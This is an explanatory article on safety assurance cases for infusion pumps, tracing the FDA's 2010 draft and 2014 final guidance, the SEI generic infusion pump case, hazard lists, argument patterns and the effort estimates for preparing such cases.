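# Assurance cases for medical devices and the FDA's infusion pump guidance

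## Why did the FDA ask infusion pump makers for a safety argument?

An assurance case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system has a stated property. Engineers most often write one to argue that a system is safe, such as a railway signalling system or the shutdown system of a nuclear reactor. In April 2010 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, issued draft guidance asking infusion pump makers to submit an assurance case when they sought permission to sell a pump. The final guidance, issued in December 2014, recommends an assurance case but does not legally require one.

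### What the pumps do and how they fail

An infusion pump delivers fluids, usually drugs, into a patient at a controlled rate. A trained user programs the rate and duration, and the pump drives the fluid down a tube, for example by pushing the piston of a syringe or running rollers along flexible tubing. Hospitals use pumps for chemotherapy, antibiotics, painkillers and liquid food. Many people with diabetes use one at home to deliver insulin. A pump can deliver very small volumes at a precise rate, which is hard to do by hand, and the FDA has always credited pumps with reducing medication errors.

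Most of the ways a pump can hurt someone involve the wrong amount of drug. Over-infusion gives the patient too much or gives it too fast. Under-infusion gives too little or none, which can be just as dangerous when the drug is keeping the patient alive. Air can also get into the line if the user has not filled the tubing properly with fluid beforehand or if a joint is loose, and a bubble that reaches the bloodstream can injure or kill.

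The FDA's *Examples of Reported Infusion Pump Problems* includes a fault called key bounce, in which the pump registers one keystroke as several, so a user who enters 10 mL per hour may get 100. amednews (2010) described a case in which a nurse meant to give heparin, a drug that prevents blood clots, at 20 mL per hour, but a keypad failure led the pump to deliver 200. Some screens did not make clear whether to enter a patient's weight in pounds or kilograms. If a user enters a 70-kilogram patient's weight as 154 pounds and the pump treats the number as kilograms, a weight-based dose will be 2.2 times too large. On some pumps, the key that started the infusion was next to the power key. Some alarms did not sound when the tubing was blocked or had air in it, while others sounded when there was no blockage. Staff who hear enough false alarms stop reacting to real ones.

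Kevin Fu, a computer scientist at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, told a committee studying device regulation about a patient's death, according to the National Academies' *Other Select Topics*. A Baxter pump displayed the message "buffer overflow", meaning that its program had tried to store more data than the allotted memory could hold, and then shut down. The patient received too little of three drugs, the pressure inside the skull rose, and brain death followed. Baxter eventually reproduced the fault and traced it to a slight coding error in a software upgrade.

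From 2005 through 2009 the FDA received about 56,000 reports of adverse events associated with infusion pumps, and manufacturers carried out 87 recalls. Both figures come from the agency itself, in the FDA's *Infusion Pump Improvement Initiative* (2010), a white paper. Fourteen of the recalls were Class I, the most serious grade, which means a reasonable probability that the product will cause serious harm or death. Another 70 were Class II, where the likely harm is temporary or reversible, or serious harm is a remote possibility. In a press release of April 2010 the FDA put the deaths among the reports at more than 500. That agrees with the breakdown in the notice announcing the draft guidance, the FDA's *Total Product Life Cycle* (2010): about 1 percent deaths, 32 percent serious injuries and 64 percent malfunctions. (In a notice of a public meeting that appeared the same day, the FDA (2010)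 gave 34 and 62 percent for injuries and malfunctions, a mismatch too small to matter here.)

A report shows only that somebody linked an event to the use of a pump, not that the pump caused harm. The patient may have been dying already, or the user may have made a mistake that no design would have prevented. In some reports, the manufacturer could not identify the problem and entered it as "unknown". The number of reports also has to be compared with the number of pumps in use. The white paper gives a market estimate of more than two million external pumps in US healthcare settings in 2006, which works out at very roughly one report a year for every 180 pumps. That rate is uncertain because pumps were also in use at home and nobody knows how many events went unreported. The recalls are better evidence about the pumps themselves, because a manufacturer that recalls a product has normally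 found something wrong with it.

The FDA was also concerned that problems occurred across manufacturers, pump types and places of use. It had been dealing with them case by case, and the same ones kept coming back. The agency concluded that many began in the pump's design, including some that at first looked like user error, since a confusing screen can lead users to make mistakes. In the 2010 notice, the FDA called many of the design problems "foreseeable and, therefore, preventable". In the final 2014 guidance, it said more mildly that better design verification and validation might avoid many injuries and adverse events. It did not quantify "many" in either document. Verification checks that a design meets its specification, for instance that one press of a key always produces one digit. Validation checks that the finished device does what its users need where they will use it, which for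 a pump might be a noisy ward at night.

### Comparing a new pump with an old one

These pumps normally reach the US market through a 510(k), a premarket submission named after a section of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. The manufacturer picks a device already legally on sale, called the predicate, and tries to show that its own device is substantially equivalent. If the two have the same intended use but different technology, the manufacturer's data must show that the new device is as safe and effective as the predicate and raises no different questions of safety and effectiveness. This process is less demanding than premarket approval, the route for most devices in the FDA's highest risk class.

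The same rules apply to many changes to a pump already on the market, because the FDA expects that most modifications could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. In April 2025 the FDA (2025) told ICU Medical that it should have filed a new 510(k) for changes that came with a software update to its Medfusion 4000 syringe pump. The company had made those changes to reduce the hazards behind a Class I recall.

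A new infusion pump could closely match the older device it was compared with, its predicate, and share that device's weaknesses. In 2010 Jeffrey Shuren, director of the FDA's Center for Devices and Radiological Health, said there had been problems with "every kind of infusion pump on the market". Software made the comparison even harder. Fu pointed out that a one-inch nail still works if it is a ten-thousandth of an inch too long, but a single computer error can turn 20 mL into 200 mL. He thought that any software device whose maker cites hardware as its predicate deserves careful assessment, and he repeated a question from David Feigal, a former director of the same FDA centre, who had asked what the first predicate for software was.

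So reviewers had to look at much more than the comparison. *Towards an Assurance Case Practice for Medical Devices* (Weinstock and Goodenough, 2009), a report from the Software Engineering Institute (SEI), a federally funded research centre at Carnegie Mellon University, lists what they received. For the most critical software, the file contained a description of the software, an analysis of its hazards (potential sources of harm, such as air in the line), a complete set of engineering requirements, an architecture chart and a design specification. It also contained an account of how the company developed the software and managed changes to it, test results at several levels, a revision history and a list of known faults not yet resolved.

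Even if each of those documents were in good order, the reviewer would still have to work out which test addressed which hazard, whether the test conditions resembled a hospital, and whether the company had overlooked a hazard. Weinstock and Goodenough wrote that examiners worked against a deadline through "piles of evidence with little to no guidance". They said the process could be inconsistent, as one would expect if every examiner has to reconstruct the reasoning alone.

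Some of the material also concerned the company's procedures more than the pump. Manufacturers followed standards such as ISO 14971, on risk management, and submitted checklists to show that they had. Ayoub, Kim and colleagues (2012), in *Assurance Cases for Model-based Development of Medical Devices*, objected that this does not evaluate the product directly, and that a good process is necessary but not sufficient. A company can follow its procedures exactly and still ship a keypad that registers one press more than once. These researchers and the SEI pair were developing assurance cases, so they had some stake in finding a need for them, and neither group measured how often reviewers missed something. Still, their account fits what the FDA was seeing in pumps already on sale.

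### Claim, argument and evidence

On this view, the file was missing the reasoning. Weinstock and Goodenough compared an assurance case to a case in court. A jury will have reasonable doubts if it hears only the prosecutor's argument and no evidence, and it will not know what to make of fingerprints and DNA results if nobody explains what they have to do with the defendant.

An assurance case therefore has three parts. The claim is a statement about the system that is either true or false. The evidence is the tests, analyses or established facts on which the manufacturer relies. The argument explains why that evidence is enough to support that claim. When the claim is about safety, the FDA uses the terms "safety assurance case" and "safety case". For air in the line, a much simplified one might run as follows:

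- Claim: the pump stops before a dangerous amount of air can reach the patient.
- Argument: a sensor detects any bubble large enough to cause harm and halts the motor, and the tests covered every flow rate and type of tubing that the pump accepts.
- Evidence: test results for the sensor and the motor cut-off, and the medical studies behind the limit on bubble size.

A conventional submission might contain the same test results but not the second line, which gives the reviewer something specific to question. For example, the reviewer might ask whether a run of small bubbles, each below the limit, could add up to a dangerous volume. The test report alone might never prompt that question. A manufacturer that has to write the second line while it is still designing the pump may also think of the question first, when changing the design is cheap. The requirement can therefore help prevent bad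 design, even though it first looks like extra paperwork.

In a real assurance case, the top claim ("the pump is safe for use on patients") splits into smaller claims, and those split again, until each is narrow enough for a piece of evidence to settle it. This soon becomes hard to follow in prose, so many authors draw it as a diagram. The usual notation is Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which Tim Kelly and colleagues developed at the University of York in the United Kingdom. Rectangles hold claims, circles hold evidence, and parallelograms hold strategies, which describe how the author breaks a claim down, for example by taking each hazard in turn. Rounded rectangles give context, such as the list of hazards or the kind of ward where the pump is meant to be used, and ovals marked with an A state assumptions. Lines join each claim to whatever supports it. A small diamond under a claim means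 the argument for it is unfinished, and a small triangle marks a blank for the manufacturer to fill in with details of its own device.

In 2009, before the FDA had adopted assurance cases as a form of submission, Weinstock and Goodenough expected that reviewers could judge a submission more quickly and accurately if they had an argument to guide them. The agency later ran a pilot with 30 submissions.

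### From early talks to the initiative of April 2010

Assurance cases came to the FDA from outside medicine. Weinstock (2011), in *Assurance Cases for Medical Devices*, noted that engineers in Europe had used them for more than 15 years for military, aviation, railway and nuclear systems. The SEI took up the method for software in 2004 and began talking to the FDA about it in 2005–2006. By late 2006 AdvaMed, the medical device industry's trade association, was also interested. It invited the SEI to speak early in 2007 and later held its own workshops. Meanwhile the University of Pennsylvania and the FDA were designing a generic infusion pump, a reference pump that belongs to no company, which let the SEI researchers practise the method without touching trade secrets.

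One person at the FDA feared that leaving assurance cases optional would create a "digital divide" between manufacturers that used them and those that did not. Weinstock and Goodenough added that forcing them on an unconvinced industry would probably fail. They reported that the FDA, industry and others were discussing specific guidance, along with a pilot for early adopters.

The FDA launched its Infusion Pump Improvement Initiative on 23 April 2010. Shuren described it as the first time the agency had used its authority across an entire class of devices, and spoke of "rampant problems" with the pumps, according to FDAnews' *FDA Targets Infusion Pumps in First Classwide Action* (2010). The same day, the FDA released the draft guidance and sent every infusion pump manufacturer a letter warning that new or modified pumps might need additional risk assessments. In the letter, it also urged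 companies to meet with the agency early in development and offered to have its experts check a pump's software code for programming errors before the formal review. Manufacturers, academics and others discussed the failures and what to do about them at a public workshop on 25 and 26 May.

The FDA used the term "assurance case" in the formal notice of the draft guidance, where section 6 was about an "Assurance Case Report." It did not use the term in the white paper or the press release, where it referred to "design and engineering information" and steps to reduce risk. The FDA also said in the white paper that it intended, in the coming months, to turn the draft into a regulation requiring makers of new and existing pumps to follow its recommendations or do something reasonably equivalent. The guidance it finished in December 2014, more than four years later, was still nonbinding.

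## What does a safety argument for an infusion pump look like?

Two research projects used the name "generic infusion pump" (GIP), so they are easy to confuse. A team from the University of Pennsylvania and the FDA compiled hazards and safety requirements for such a pump. Weinstock and Goodenough, at the SEI, wrote an assurance case.

### The hazard lists

To build formal models of pumps (mathematical descriptions that a computer can check exhaustively), the Pennsylvania and FDA team needed to know what a pump must never do. *Formal Methods Based Development of a PCA Infusion Pump Reference Model* (Arney, Jetley and colleagues, 2007) describes how they worked this out for the patient-controlled analgesia (PCA) pump, which gives painkillers at a steady rate and lets the patient press a button for an extra dose, called a bolus. They drew a diagram of the whole system and listed hazards for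 each part, starting with those common to all infusion pumps, then adding those of small-volume pumps and finally those of PCA pumps. They also consulted safety standards and published evaluations of pumps.

They then matched hazards with requirements. For air in the line, the pump has to stop before it can push a bubble through the tube and into the patient:

T_stop < V_tubing / (S_pump + T_pump × S_pump)

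T_stop is the time within which the pump must stop, V_tubing is the volume of the tubing, S_pump is the pump's maximum speed and T_pump is the tolerance on that speed. If the tubing holds 0.5 mL and the pump runs at up to 100 mL per hour, give or take 10 percent, the pump must stop within 0.5/110 of an hour, or about 16 seconds. The requirement has to hold for the smallest tubing that fits the pump. To prevent an overdose, the pump may give a bolus only if the total stays under a preset maximum and enough time has passed since the last bolus.

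Some hazards did not get their own design requirement. A child or a pet at home might pull on the tubing, but the pump's sensors detect only the resulting leak or blockage. The researchers therefore relied on the existing alarms and on locking the controls instead of writing a separate requirement for misuse.

The fuller list is *Generic Infusion Pump Hazard Analysis and Safety Requirements Version 1.0* (2009), by David Arney, Raoul Jetley, Paul Jones, Insup Lee, Arnab Ray, Oleg Sokolsky and Yi Zhang, who planned to use it to generate tests for real pumps. Zhang, Jones and Jetley followed it in 2010 with *A Hazard Analysis for a Generic Insulin Infusion Pump*. They consulted manufacturers, clinicians and pump users, read adverse event reports, and set out the hazards and their contributing factors in tables, which they hoped would grow into a reference standard for insulin pump safety. In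 2011, they and Ray published a set of safety requirements for insulin pump software.

These documents cover what can go wrong with a pump and what the pump should do about it, but none is an assurance case, because none contains an argument that a particular pump does what it should. The researchers also did not say that the lists were complete. Arney and his co-authors thought the best way to find missing requirements was to build a working system from the ones they had, and the project's website, UPenn's *The Generic Infusion Pump (GIP)*, does not claim that its material is complete or correct.

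Weinstock and Goodenough had planned to write their assurance case for the Pennsylvania design, but instead used the design as inspiration for an imaginary pump. They gave this pump barcode readers and a drug library, which stores the dose limits that the hospital sets for each drug. "The GIP assurance case" usually refers to their case, published in October 2009.

### Working back from a flat battery

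Their clearest example is the battery, which a pump needs so that a patient can walk to the bathroom or around the ward. If the battery runs out, the infusion stops. An engineer might write a requirement that the pump, when on battery power, raise a visible and an audible alarm between 10 and 15 minutes before the battery dies.

A manufacturer can argue fairly easily that a pump meets this requirement. It runs the battery down many times and records when the alarm starts. Old batteries lose power faster than new ones, and the load on the pump also affects battery life, so the tests have to include batteries of different ages and a mixture of loads. Adding an analysis of the algorithm that estimates the remaining battery life makes the argument stronger than test results alone.

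Even if all of this is in order, the patient could still be in danger. A reviewer could confirm that the pump meets the time limits but couldn't tell whether those limits are right. The tests do not show that 10 minutes is long enough for a nurse to stop what they are doing, get to the pump and plug it in, and the nurse might not hear the alarm. The upper limit is also unexplained, since the requirement doesn't state whether an alarm at 20 minutes would do any harm.

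Weinstock and Goodenough then rebuilt the argument from the top:

- Claim: the pump is safe for use on patients.
  - Strategy: take each hazard in turn, including over-infusion and under-infusion.
    - Strategy for under-infusion: take each cause in turn, including a flat battery, a blocked line and faulty calibration.
      - Claim: the manufacturer has adequately mitigated the hazard of a flat battery.
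        - Claim: the caregiver gets notice soon enough before the battery runs out, but not too soon.
          - Claim: the alarms start 10 to 15 minutes before the battery runs out. (Evidence: the battery tests and the analysis of the algorithm.)
          - Claim: 10 minutes is enough time to act in the setting where staff will use the pump.
          - Claim: staff in that setting will hear the alarm and recognise it.

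The original requirement is now one of three claims at the bottom. The other two are about the ward, so battery tests cannot support them. A manufacturer might instead time nurses' responses to alarms, or measure the alarm against the noise of a busy intensive care unit. The upper limit is now justified too, because a caregiver may ignore an alarm that comes too early.

The claim about hearing the alarm could itself require a large argument. Several devices may be sounding at once, and someone has to decide which alarm takes priority and whether this one should get louder when five or three minutes remain. Weinstock and Goodenough accepted a shorter argument where the hazard is less important, or where industry and regulators already agree on how to control it.

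They acknowledged that a case built on requirements looks more straightforward, since manufacturers and regulators are used to stating requirements and testing against them. They still found a case built on hazards more convincing, because a safety requirement exists to address some hazard, and nobody can judge whether the requirement is good enough if the case leaves that hazard out.

Requirements also work poorly for events that the pump cannot control. For example, no pump can always meet a requirement to deliver the prescribed amount of the prescribed drug, because a user may enter the wrong rate and the pump cannot clear a blocked line by itself. A manufacturer can, however, support the claim that it has mitigated the possibility of an incorrect dose, for instance by including an alarm that brings someone to fix the problem. In practice the two approaches mix, since showing that a pump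 meets a requirement often means dealing with the hazards that could prevent it from doing so.

Arguing over hazards has its own weakness, because the argument depends on a complete list of hazards. The top-level strategy in the SEI case is to argue over "all known hazards". If nobody has thought of a hazard, the case will not address it but will still look complete.

### Programming the pump

Weinstock and Goodenough meant to write a complete case, but they had limited resources, so they chose one important part, how a caregiver programs the pump. They split the hazards into unsafe programming and pump malfunction, and left malfunction undeveloped. They also set aside hazards such as a top-heavy stand that could fall on the patient.

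The programming branch starts with an assumption that excludes mistakes no pump could catch, such as a doctor prescribing amoxicillin, an antibiotic, instead of acenocoumarol, which prevents blood clots. For all other cases, the argument is that the caregiver programs the pump accurately and that the values are suitable for the patient and the drug. The first three claims in this table support the claim of accuracy.

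| Claim | Argument | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The values are the ones the caregiver meant to enter | Barcodes replace typing where possible; for typed values, the design guards against keypad errors, wrong units, missing values and misreading inside the pump | Assurance cases for the barcode reader and the input checks; keypad and software designs; test results |
| The values match the prescription | Caregivers check their entries against the prescription, with a second caregiver in settings such as intensive care; staff receive regular training | Procedures manual; training materials; training logs |
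| Entry errors are rare | Staff log errors when they discover them, and the chief nurse reviews the log at least monthly | Error log; procedures manual |
| The values suit the patient and the drug | The pump has the right patient details, knows which drug it is delivering and has a suitable volume and timing | None given |

The argument about the keypad is the most detailed. The keys are far enough apart that one finger will not press two, their markings are unambiguous, and the layout follows good practice in interface design. The keypad also has protection against key bounce, a fault that can turn 10 mL per hour into 100. The evidence for that protection is a design document with its own small assurance case, plus error logs with few or no bounce problems.

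These logs are weaker evidence than the design documents. A manufacturer seeking permission to sell a new pump has no log from hospital use, unless it borrows one from an earlier model. Staff can record only the errors they notice, so a wrong digit that nobody catches is never logged. Weinstock and Goodenough themselves warned in their advice to reviewers that a history of few incidents is only indirect evidence that a hazard is under control.

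The claim about matching the prescription depends on what hospital staff do. Even with good training materials, a company cannot ensure that a short-staffed ward will have a second nurse check every entry. The argument may therefore hold in one hospital and fail in another that uses the same pump.

Much of the evidence also had yet to be written. The pump was imaginary, and five of the 14 items in the programming branch are or include further assurance cases, such as one for the barcode reader. The part about suitable values has no evidence at all because Weinstock and Goodenough only outlined it. Readers can learn from the example how to lay out an argument, but it could not establish that a pump was safe, and Weinstock and Goodenough did not present it as doing so.

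### Argument patterns

Writing all this from scratch for every pump would be slow, and much of it would be the same each time. Tim Kelly, whose notation the SEI researchers used, had proposed safety case patterns. A pattern is a template for an argument, with instructions for use and blanks that the manufacturer fills in with details of its product.

Weinstock and Goodenough built a safety argument from the FDA's 2000 guidance on testing whether people can use a device safely. The guidance lists ways these tests can mislead. The volunteers may be more capable or better motivated than ordinary users, and some may have helped develop the device. They may behave differently because the manufacturer is paying for the study. They may also have had longer or more recent training than real users would get. The staff recording the results may help them, perhaps unintentionally.

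In the pattern, the main claim is that the user interface is usable and discourages errors. The blank for evidence takes the manufacturer's own test results, which should show a low error rate. Beneath it, each warning becomes a claim that the manufacturer has to support:

- The manufacturer's sponsorship did not bias how the test users behaved.
- The people collecting data were unable or unlikely to help them.
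- Their training was no more recent or extensive than real users would receive.
- They were typical of real users in ability, motivation and knowledge of the device.

For example, the manufacturer might support the claim about ability by showing that it picked its test users at random from the staff of a medical facility. If it used its own engineers, it would have no convincing evidence for the claim.

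This is an example of a general pattern that Weinstock and Goodenough called "Hazards to Evidence". They reasoned that any evidence might be defective, so a good argument lists the ways it could mislead and addresses each one. The argument also followed this pattern for the battery tests by addressing old batteries and varying loads.

Patterns should help reviewers as well. Once reviewers have accepted a pattern, they need to check only that its assumptions still hold and that the new evidence is good enough when another submission uses it. Weinstock and Goodenough noticed that the resulting list of evidence looks very similar to the old process-based checklist, except that each item now supports a particular claim. This difference matters only if people keep reading the claims, because a manufacturer could fill in a familiar pattern with no more thought than it gave the checklist.

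### What later researchers added

The Pennsylvania and FDA researchers then built software from their model and argued that it was safe. In *Safety-Assured Development of the GPCA Infusion Pump Software*, Kim, Ayoub and colleagues (2011) translated the FDA's model of a generic PCA pump into a form that a program called a model checker could search for violations of the safety requirements. They generated code from the checked model, wrote code by hand to connect it to the hardware, and ran it on a real pump. They then tested whether the code behaved as the model did.

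Ayoub, Kim and colleagues turned this process into a reusable argument in *A Safety Case Pattern for Model-Based Development Approach*. The manufacturer argues that the model is correct, that the method of turning it into software is trustworthy, and that tests of the finished software confirm the result. This is much stronger than a few test results, because a model checker covers every state the model can reach, but it covers only what is in the model. For example, the pump's self-test at start-up was required to finish within a set time. The model contained no details of the self-test, so the researchers checked instead that the pump raised an alarm if the test overran.

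Other requirements could not be entered into the model checker. *Understanding Evidence* (Lee and Sokolsky, 2013) gives the example of a requirement for "a clear indication" on the display, which is too vague to express mathematically. Lee and Sokolsky treated the failure as useful evidence that the requirement needed better wording. Ayoub and colleagues also proposed keeping the main argument short by moving doubts about tools and evidence into a separate confidence argument. To find gaps, they suggested looking for branches that do not end in evidence. They reported in 2012 that manufacturers were already using some parts of the project to prepare 510(k) submissions.

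A pump that works with other devices needs a larger argument. In *A Safety Argument Strategy for PCA Closed-Loop Systems*, Feng, King and colleagues (2014) considered a PCA pump that a computer stops when a sensor on the patient's finger shows too little oxygen in the blood. Their main claim was that this system is at least as safe as the pump alone with respect to overdose, which is similar to comparing a device with its predicate. They argued that the computer removes some risks and adds only small ones, such as nurses checking on the patient less often because they trust the automation. The proposal is an outline, and most of its branches end without evidence.

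Some researchers tried to keep the safety argument consistent with the engineering as it changed. Ray and Cleaveland (2013), in *Constructing Safety Assurance Cases for Medical Devices*, proposed linking the top safety claims to the test results through hazards and requirements. Wardziński and Jarzębowicz (2016), in *Towards Safety Case Integration with Hazard Analysis for Medical Devices*, used the manufacturer's hazard table to fill in an argument pattern. If an engineer rewrites the cause of a hazard in the table, the software can find the matching claim and update it. At the time, it could not handle a new cause, which needs a new branch of argument. Copying a table into a diagram also does not reveal what is missing from the table, and they left that problem to a separate confidence case.

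Research on number entry shows how much a safety case can leave out. The SEI case covered the subject in a handful of claims. In *A Generic User Interface Architecture for Analyzing Use Hazards*, Masci, Zhang and colleagues (2014) studied incident reports and commercial pumps and identified 60 potential design errors in number-entry software, a list they called "by no means exhaustive". One pump did not allow decimals for values of 100 or more. If a user typed 100.1, it ignored the decimal point without warning and registered 1001. On another, if a user entering a rate of 109 mL per hour paused after "10", the pump accepted 10 and moved on to the next setting. In the SEI case, the dropped decimal point would fall under a single claim, that the design guards against misreading values internally. A manufacturer could support that claim with many test results without ever having typed 100.1.

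In *Developing Compelling Safety Cases*, Hawkins (2025) addresses incomplete lists by changing how people write the argument. Critics of safety cases had objected that someone who sets out to show a system is safe will tend to look for evidence that it is. In Hawkins's method, the developer stops after each layer of the argument and looks for ways it could be wrong, and then an independent reviewer does the same.

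Hawkins demonstrated this on a simple insulin pump whose hazard log contained three entries: blood sugar too low, blood sugar too high, and infection. The challenges were that the design document might not match the pump as manufactured, that someone might modify the pump, that hospital staff might use it in an unplanned way, and that the log might be incomplete. A report of allergic reactions to the materials in earlier pumps was also evidence against the log. Hawkins answered the modification challenge with tests showing that the pump was tamper-proof. Hawkins added allergy to the log and gave it its own claim in the argument. To address other hazards the log might have missed, Hawkins called for a confidence argument about how the company had compiled the log, and for a reporting system to catch new hazards once the pump was in use.

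The method also separates claims about hospital practice more clearly than the SEI case did. Hawkins put training records and audits of how staff use the pump into a separate operational argument, and accepted that some of this evidence will not exist until the pump is in use. The insulin pump was a teaching example with a very short hazard log, and Hawkins left trials on more complex systems and trials by independent developers for later work.

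## What does the FDA ask manufacturers to submit, and how much work is it?

The FDA estimated that preparing an assurance case for an infusion pump takes 112 hours on top of the engineering work manufacturers already have to do. Industry estimates ranged from 560 hours to three years of one person's time.

### From the draft to the final guidance

In the 2010 draft, the FDA asked manufacturers to show substantial equivalence through an "assurance case report". It listed 56 potential hazards and recommended that manufacturers address those that applied to their pump. In 2011, Weinstock summarised the draft as covering nine areas of hazard, from electrical faults to mistakes in use, along with information security and any design decisions that affected safety.

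The FDA later described this text as a "special control draft guidance" in a Federal Register notice of December 2014. Special controls are requirements for a particular type of device, in addition to the general rules for all devices. They would have made the recommendations binding, as the agency had planned in its white paper, but the draft itself never had legal effect. By August 2010, device makers were questioning several parts of the draft and asking for more time, as FDAnews reported in *Draft Infusion Pump Guidance Needs Work, Devicemakers Say* (2010).

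The FDA issued the final text, *Infusion Pumps Total Product Life Cycle* (2014), as ordinary guidance. The agency also appeared to soften its expectations about clinical studies, according to a trade press report, The Gray Sheet's *Final Guidance* (2014). The final text recommends a clinical study when simulated-use tests alone cannot support the safety argument, for instance because the pump's technology differs from its predicate's. The manufacturer needs the FDA's approval before starting such a study.

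In FDA guidance, "should" means that the agency recommends something but does not require it. A manufacturer can therefore use another approach instead of an assurance case, provided that it satisfies the law. The law still requires the manufacturer to demonstrate substantial equivalence. FDA regulations also require a 510(k) to explain, with supporting data, how the device resembles or differs from comparable products. The agency can inspect a pump manufacturer before clearing its device, and may withhold clearance because of what it finds.

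In practice, leaving out the case may be difficult. In *Safety Assurance Case* (2014), a statement justifying the paperwork, the FDA argued that a reviewer would probably overlook important information without a systematic comparison. A manufacturer that submits no case has to overcome that concern in some other way. The FDA has also blurred the distinction between a recommendation and a requirement. Its page about the pump initiative lists "establishing additional requirements" among the agency's actions, and the guidance is the first accomplishment listed.

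### What goes into the case

The final guidance calls for an argument that the pump adequately addresses the hazards of its intended use and setting. Eight months earlier, in its paperwork statement, the FDA had written that the case should show the pump to be "comparably safe". A pump that copies a poor predicate might meet that standard and still leave a serious hazard unaddressed. The final wording is therefore more demanding, although the legal test for clearance is still a comparison.

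The FDA defines claim, argument and evidence much as Weinstock and Goodenough did, with some additions. A claim can be about the whole system or one of its subsystems. The argument can be deterministic, probabilistic or qualitative, and should address how confident the reader can be that the evidence is sufficient. Research conclusions and expert opinions count as evidence, alongside facts, analyses and test data.

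The "system" includes the pump, the tubing and drug container, any network the pump connects to, the patient, the user and the surroundings. A manufacturer therefore can't exclude a hazard simply because it begins with a weak wireless signal or a tired nurse.

The FDA names four system hazards, and the case should show that the manufacturer has dealt with the causes of each:

- **Infusion delivery error:** the pump attempts to deliver the intended drug but gets the time, dose, volume, patient or site in the body wrong. This covers too much, too little and too late.
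- **Incorrect therapy:** the patient does not get the intended drug because someone or something selected the wrong substance.
- **Biological or chemical contamination:** someone comes into unintended contact with a substance, or has an unintended physical response to an intended one.
- **Traumatic injury:** burns, cuts, electric shocks and similar harm, including air in the bloodstream.

Eight tables then give examples of what can lead to these outcomes. Here is one entry from each:

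| Source | Hazard | Possible cause |
|---|---|---|
| Operational | Air in the infusion line | The user has not filled the tubing properly |
| Environmental | Pump malfunction | Interference from a mobile phone |
| Electrical | Overheating | Faulty heat sink |
| Hardware | Wrong dose entered | Protection against key bounce fails |
| Software | Program error while running | Buffer overflow |
| Mechanical | Infusion stops | The pump motor fails |
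| Biological and chemical | Drug loses potency | The drug sticks to the device's materials |
| Use | User ignores warnings | The warnings appear too often |

Buffer overflow and key bounce had already occurred in real pumps. Some entries closely match the University of Pennsylvania's hazard list for the generic infusion pump, part of which Weinstock reproduced in his talk. For example, both lists give "insufficient cooling/faulty heat sink" as a cause of overheating.

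The tables contain just under 60 hazards, some in more than one table, so the final list is about as long as the draft's. The FDA presents them as examples of how to do an analysis. Each manufacturer should look for further hazards in its own design, using published research, customer complaints, adverse event reports and recall databases for similar pumps. It should also consider predictable misuse, security breaches, storage, transport and maintenance. The agency recommends a separate confidence case for the hazard analysis.

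Every newly developed pump should have its own assurance case, though a manufacturer can reuse an argument pattern. An existing pump that has never had a case should get one if the manufacturer submits a 510(k) to modify it. The FDA advises writing the case while designing the pump and keeping it up to date throughout the product's life. The length of the argument should depend on how risky and complex the pump is and how well people understand its risks.

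The FDA does not prescribe a format for the assurance case, so manufacturers don't have to draw diagrams in Goal Structuring Notation. It encourages them to reuse the risk management work they have already done under ISO 14971.

The guidance is much more specific about tests. For each test that verifies the design, the manufacturer should explain why the requirement matters, how the tested unit relates to the finished product and what result would count as a pass. The manufacturer should also describe the method, results and conclusions and, where relevant, how the set-up resembles clinical use. A manufacturer that relies on an alarm to control a hazard should justify that choice and consider both false and missed alarms. If the case cites a standard, it should also address whether the standard suits the pump.

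### Following one software fault

An off-by-one error is a counting mistake. Programs often store data in an array, a numbered list in the computer's memory, and a program with this error goes one place too far or stops one place short. The FDA uses it as an example of an unresolved anomaly, a bug that the manufacturer knows about but has not fixed. The guidance does not follow the bug through to a patient, so the pump and the numbers here are invented:

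- **Cause:** the pump stores drug concentrations in an array, and the program reads the entry after the correct one. The bag contains 1 mg of drug per mL, but the program reads 0.2 mg per mL.
- **Hazard:** the prescription is for 2 mg per hour, so the pump should run at 2 mL per hour. It calculates 10 mL per hour instead.
- **System hazard:** this is an infusion delivery error, because the patient would receive 10 mg per hour, five times the prescribed dose.
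- **Control:** before the infusion starts, a separate part of the program looks up the concentration by the drug's name. If the two values differ, the pump refuses to start.
- **Evidence:** the manufacturer tests the first, last and several other drugs in the array, and deliberately inserts wrong values to check that the pump refuses to start.

The FDA asks for the bug's symptoms, its location in the code and a description of how to fix it. The manufacturer should also search the rest of the software for the same mistake and provide evidence that it checked every array for off-by-one errors. This is sensible because a programmer who miscounts once may well have done so elsewhere. The FDA also asks for a coupling analysis, which identifies every part of the software that uses the faulty code and shows that none of them causes a problem as a result.

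Finally, the manufacturer has to explain why the bug could not cause harm. That would be hard for this pump because, although the control prevents the overdose, a pump that refuses to start delays treatment, which the FDA also counts as an infusion delivery error. Fixing the bug would be easier than defending it. A manufacturer might have a better argument for leaving in an off-by-one error that drops the oldest log entry from a service menu.

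The FDA also asks manufacturers to analyze the control itself, considering what would happen if it failed to act, acted unsafely, acted at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or stopped too soon or lasted too long. For instance, the check in this example might block a correct infusion.

*The Role of Evidence in the Review of Infusion Pumps* (Chapman, 2015) also includes the array search. In these slides for a software certification group, Richard Chapman, the FDA's contact for questions about safety cases, collected the guidance's passages on evidence. Manufacturers therefore had good reason to expect reviewers to look for this kind of detail.

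### Templates and instructions

Manufacturers had help structuring their assurance cases. By 2013, a commenter whom the FDA did not name had developed an Infusion Pump Assurance Case (IPAC) report template. The FDA spent two years working on argument structures for the final guidance and for technical reports by the Association for the Advancement of Medical Instrumentation (AAMI), which writes standards for medical devices.

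The January 2019 edition of AAMI's report TIR38, *Medical device safety assurance case guidance* (2019), explains in 51 pages how to complete an assurance case report for an infusion pump. AAMI describes its worked example as detailed but "strictly hypothetical". The catalogue entry offers help to "comply with the new additional FDA pre-market requirements". That wording is stronger than the FDA's guidance, but many manufacturers may see the guidance that way.

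### How many hours?

Under the Paperwork Reduction Act, a US agency needs approval from the White House's Office of Management and Budget before it collects information from the public, and it must estimate how long people will spend providing that information. This requirement led to a public argument about how much work an assurance case takes.

In 2010 the FDA estimated that each of the 56 hazards in the draft guidance would take a manufacturer one hour, or 56 hours in total. One commenter objected that this was far too little, because manufacturers have to re-examine each hazard at several stages of development. The commenter added that nobody could estimate the time well without more specific guidance on what to write. The FDA agreed that an hour was too short and doubled the total to 112 hours in the Federal Register's *Agency Information Collection Activities; Proposed Collection;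 Comment Request* (2013).

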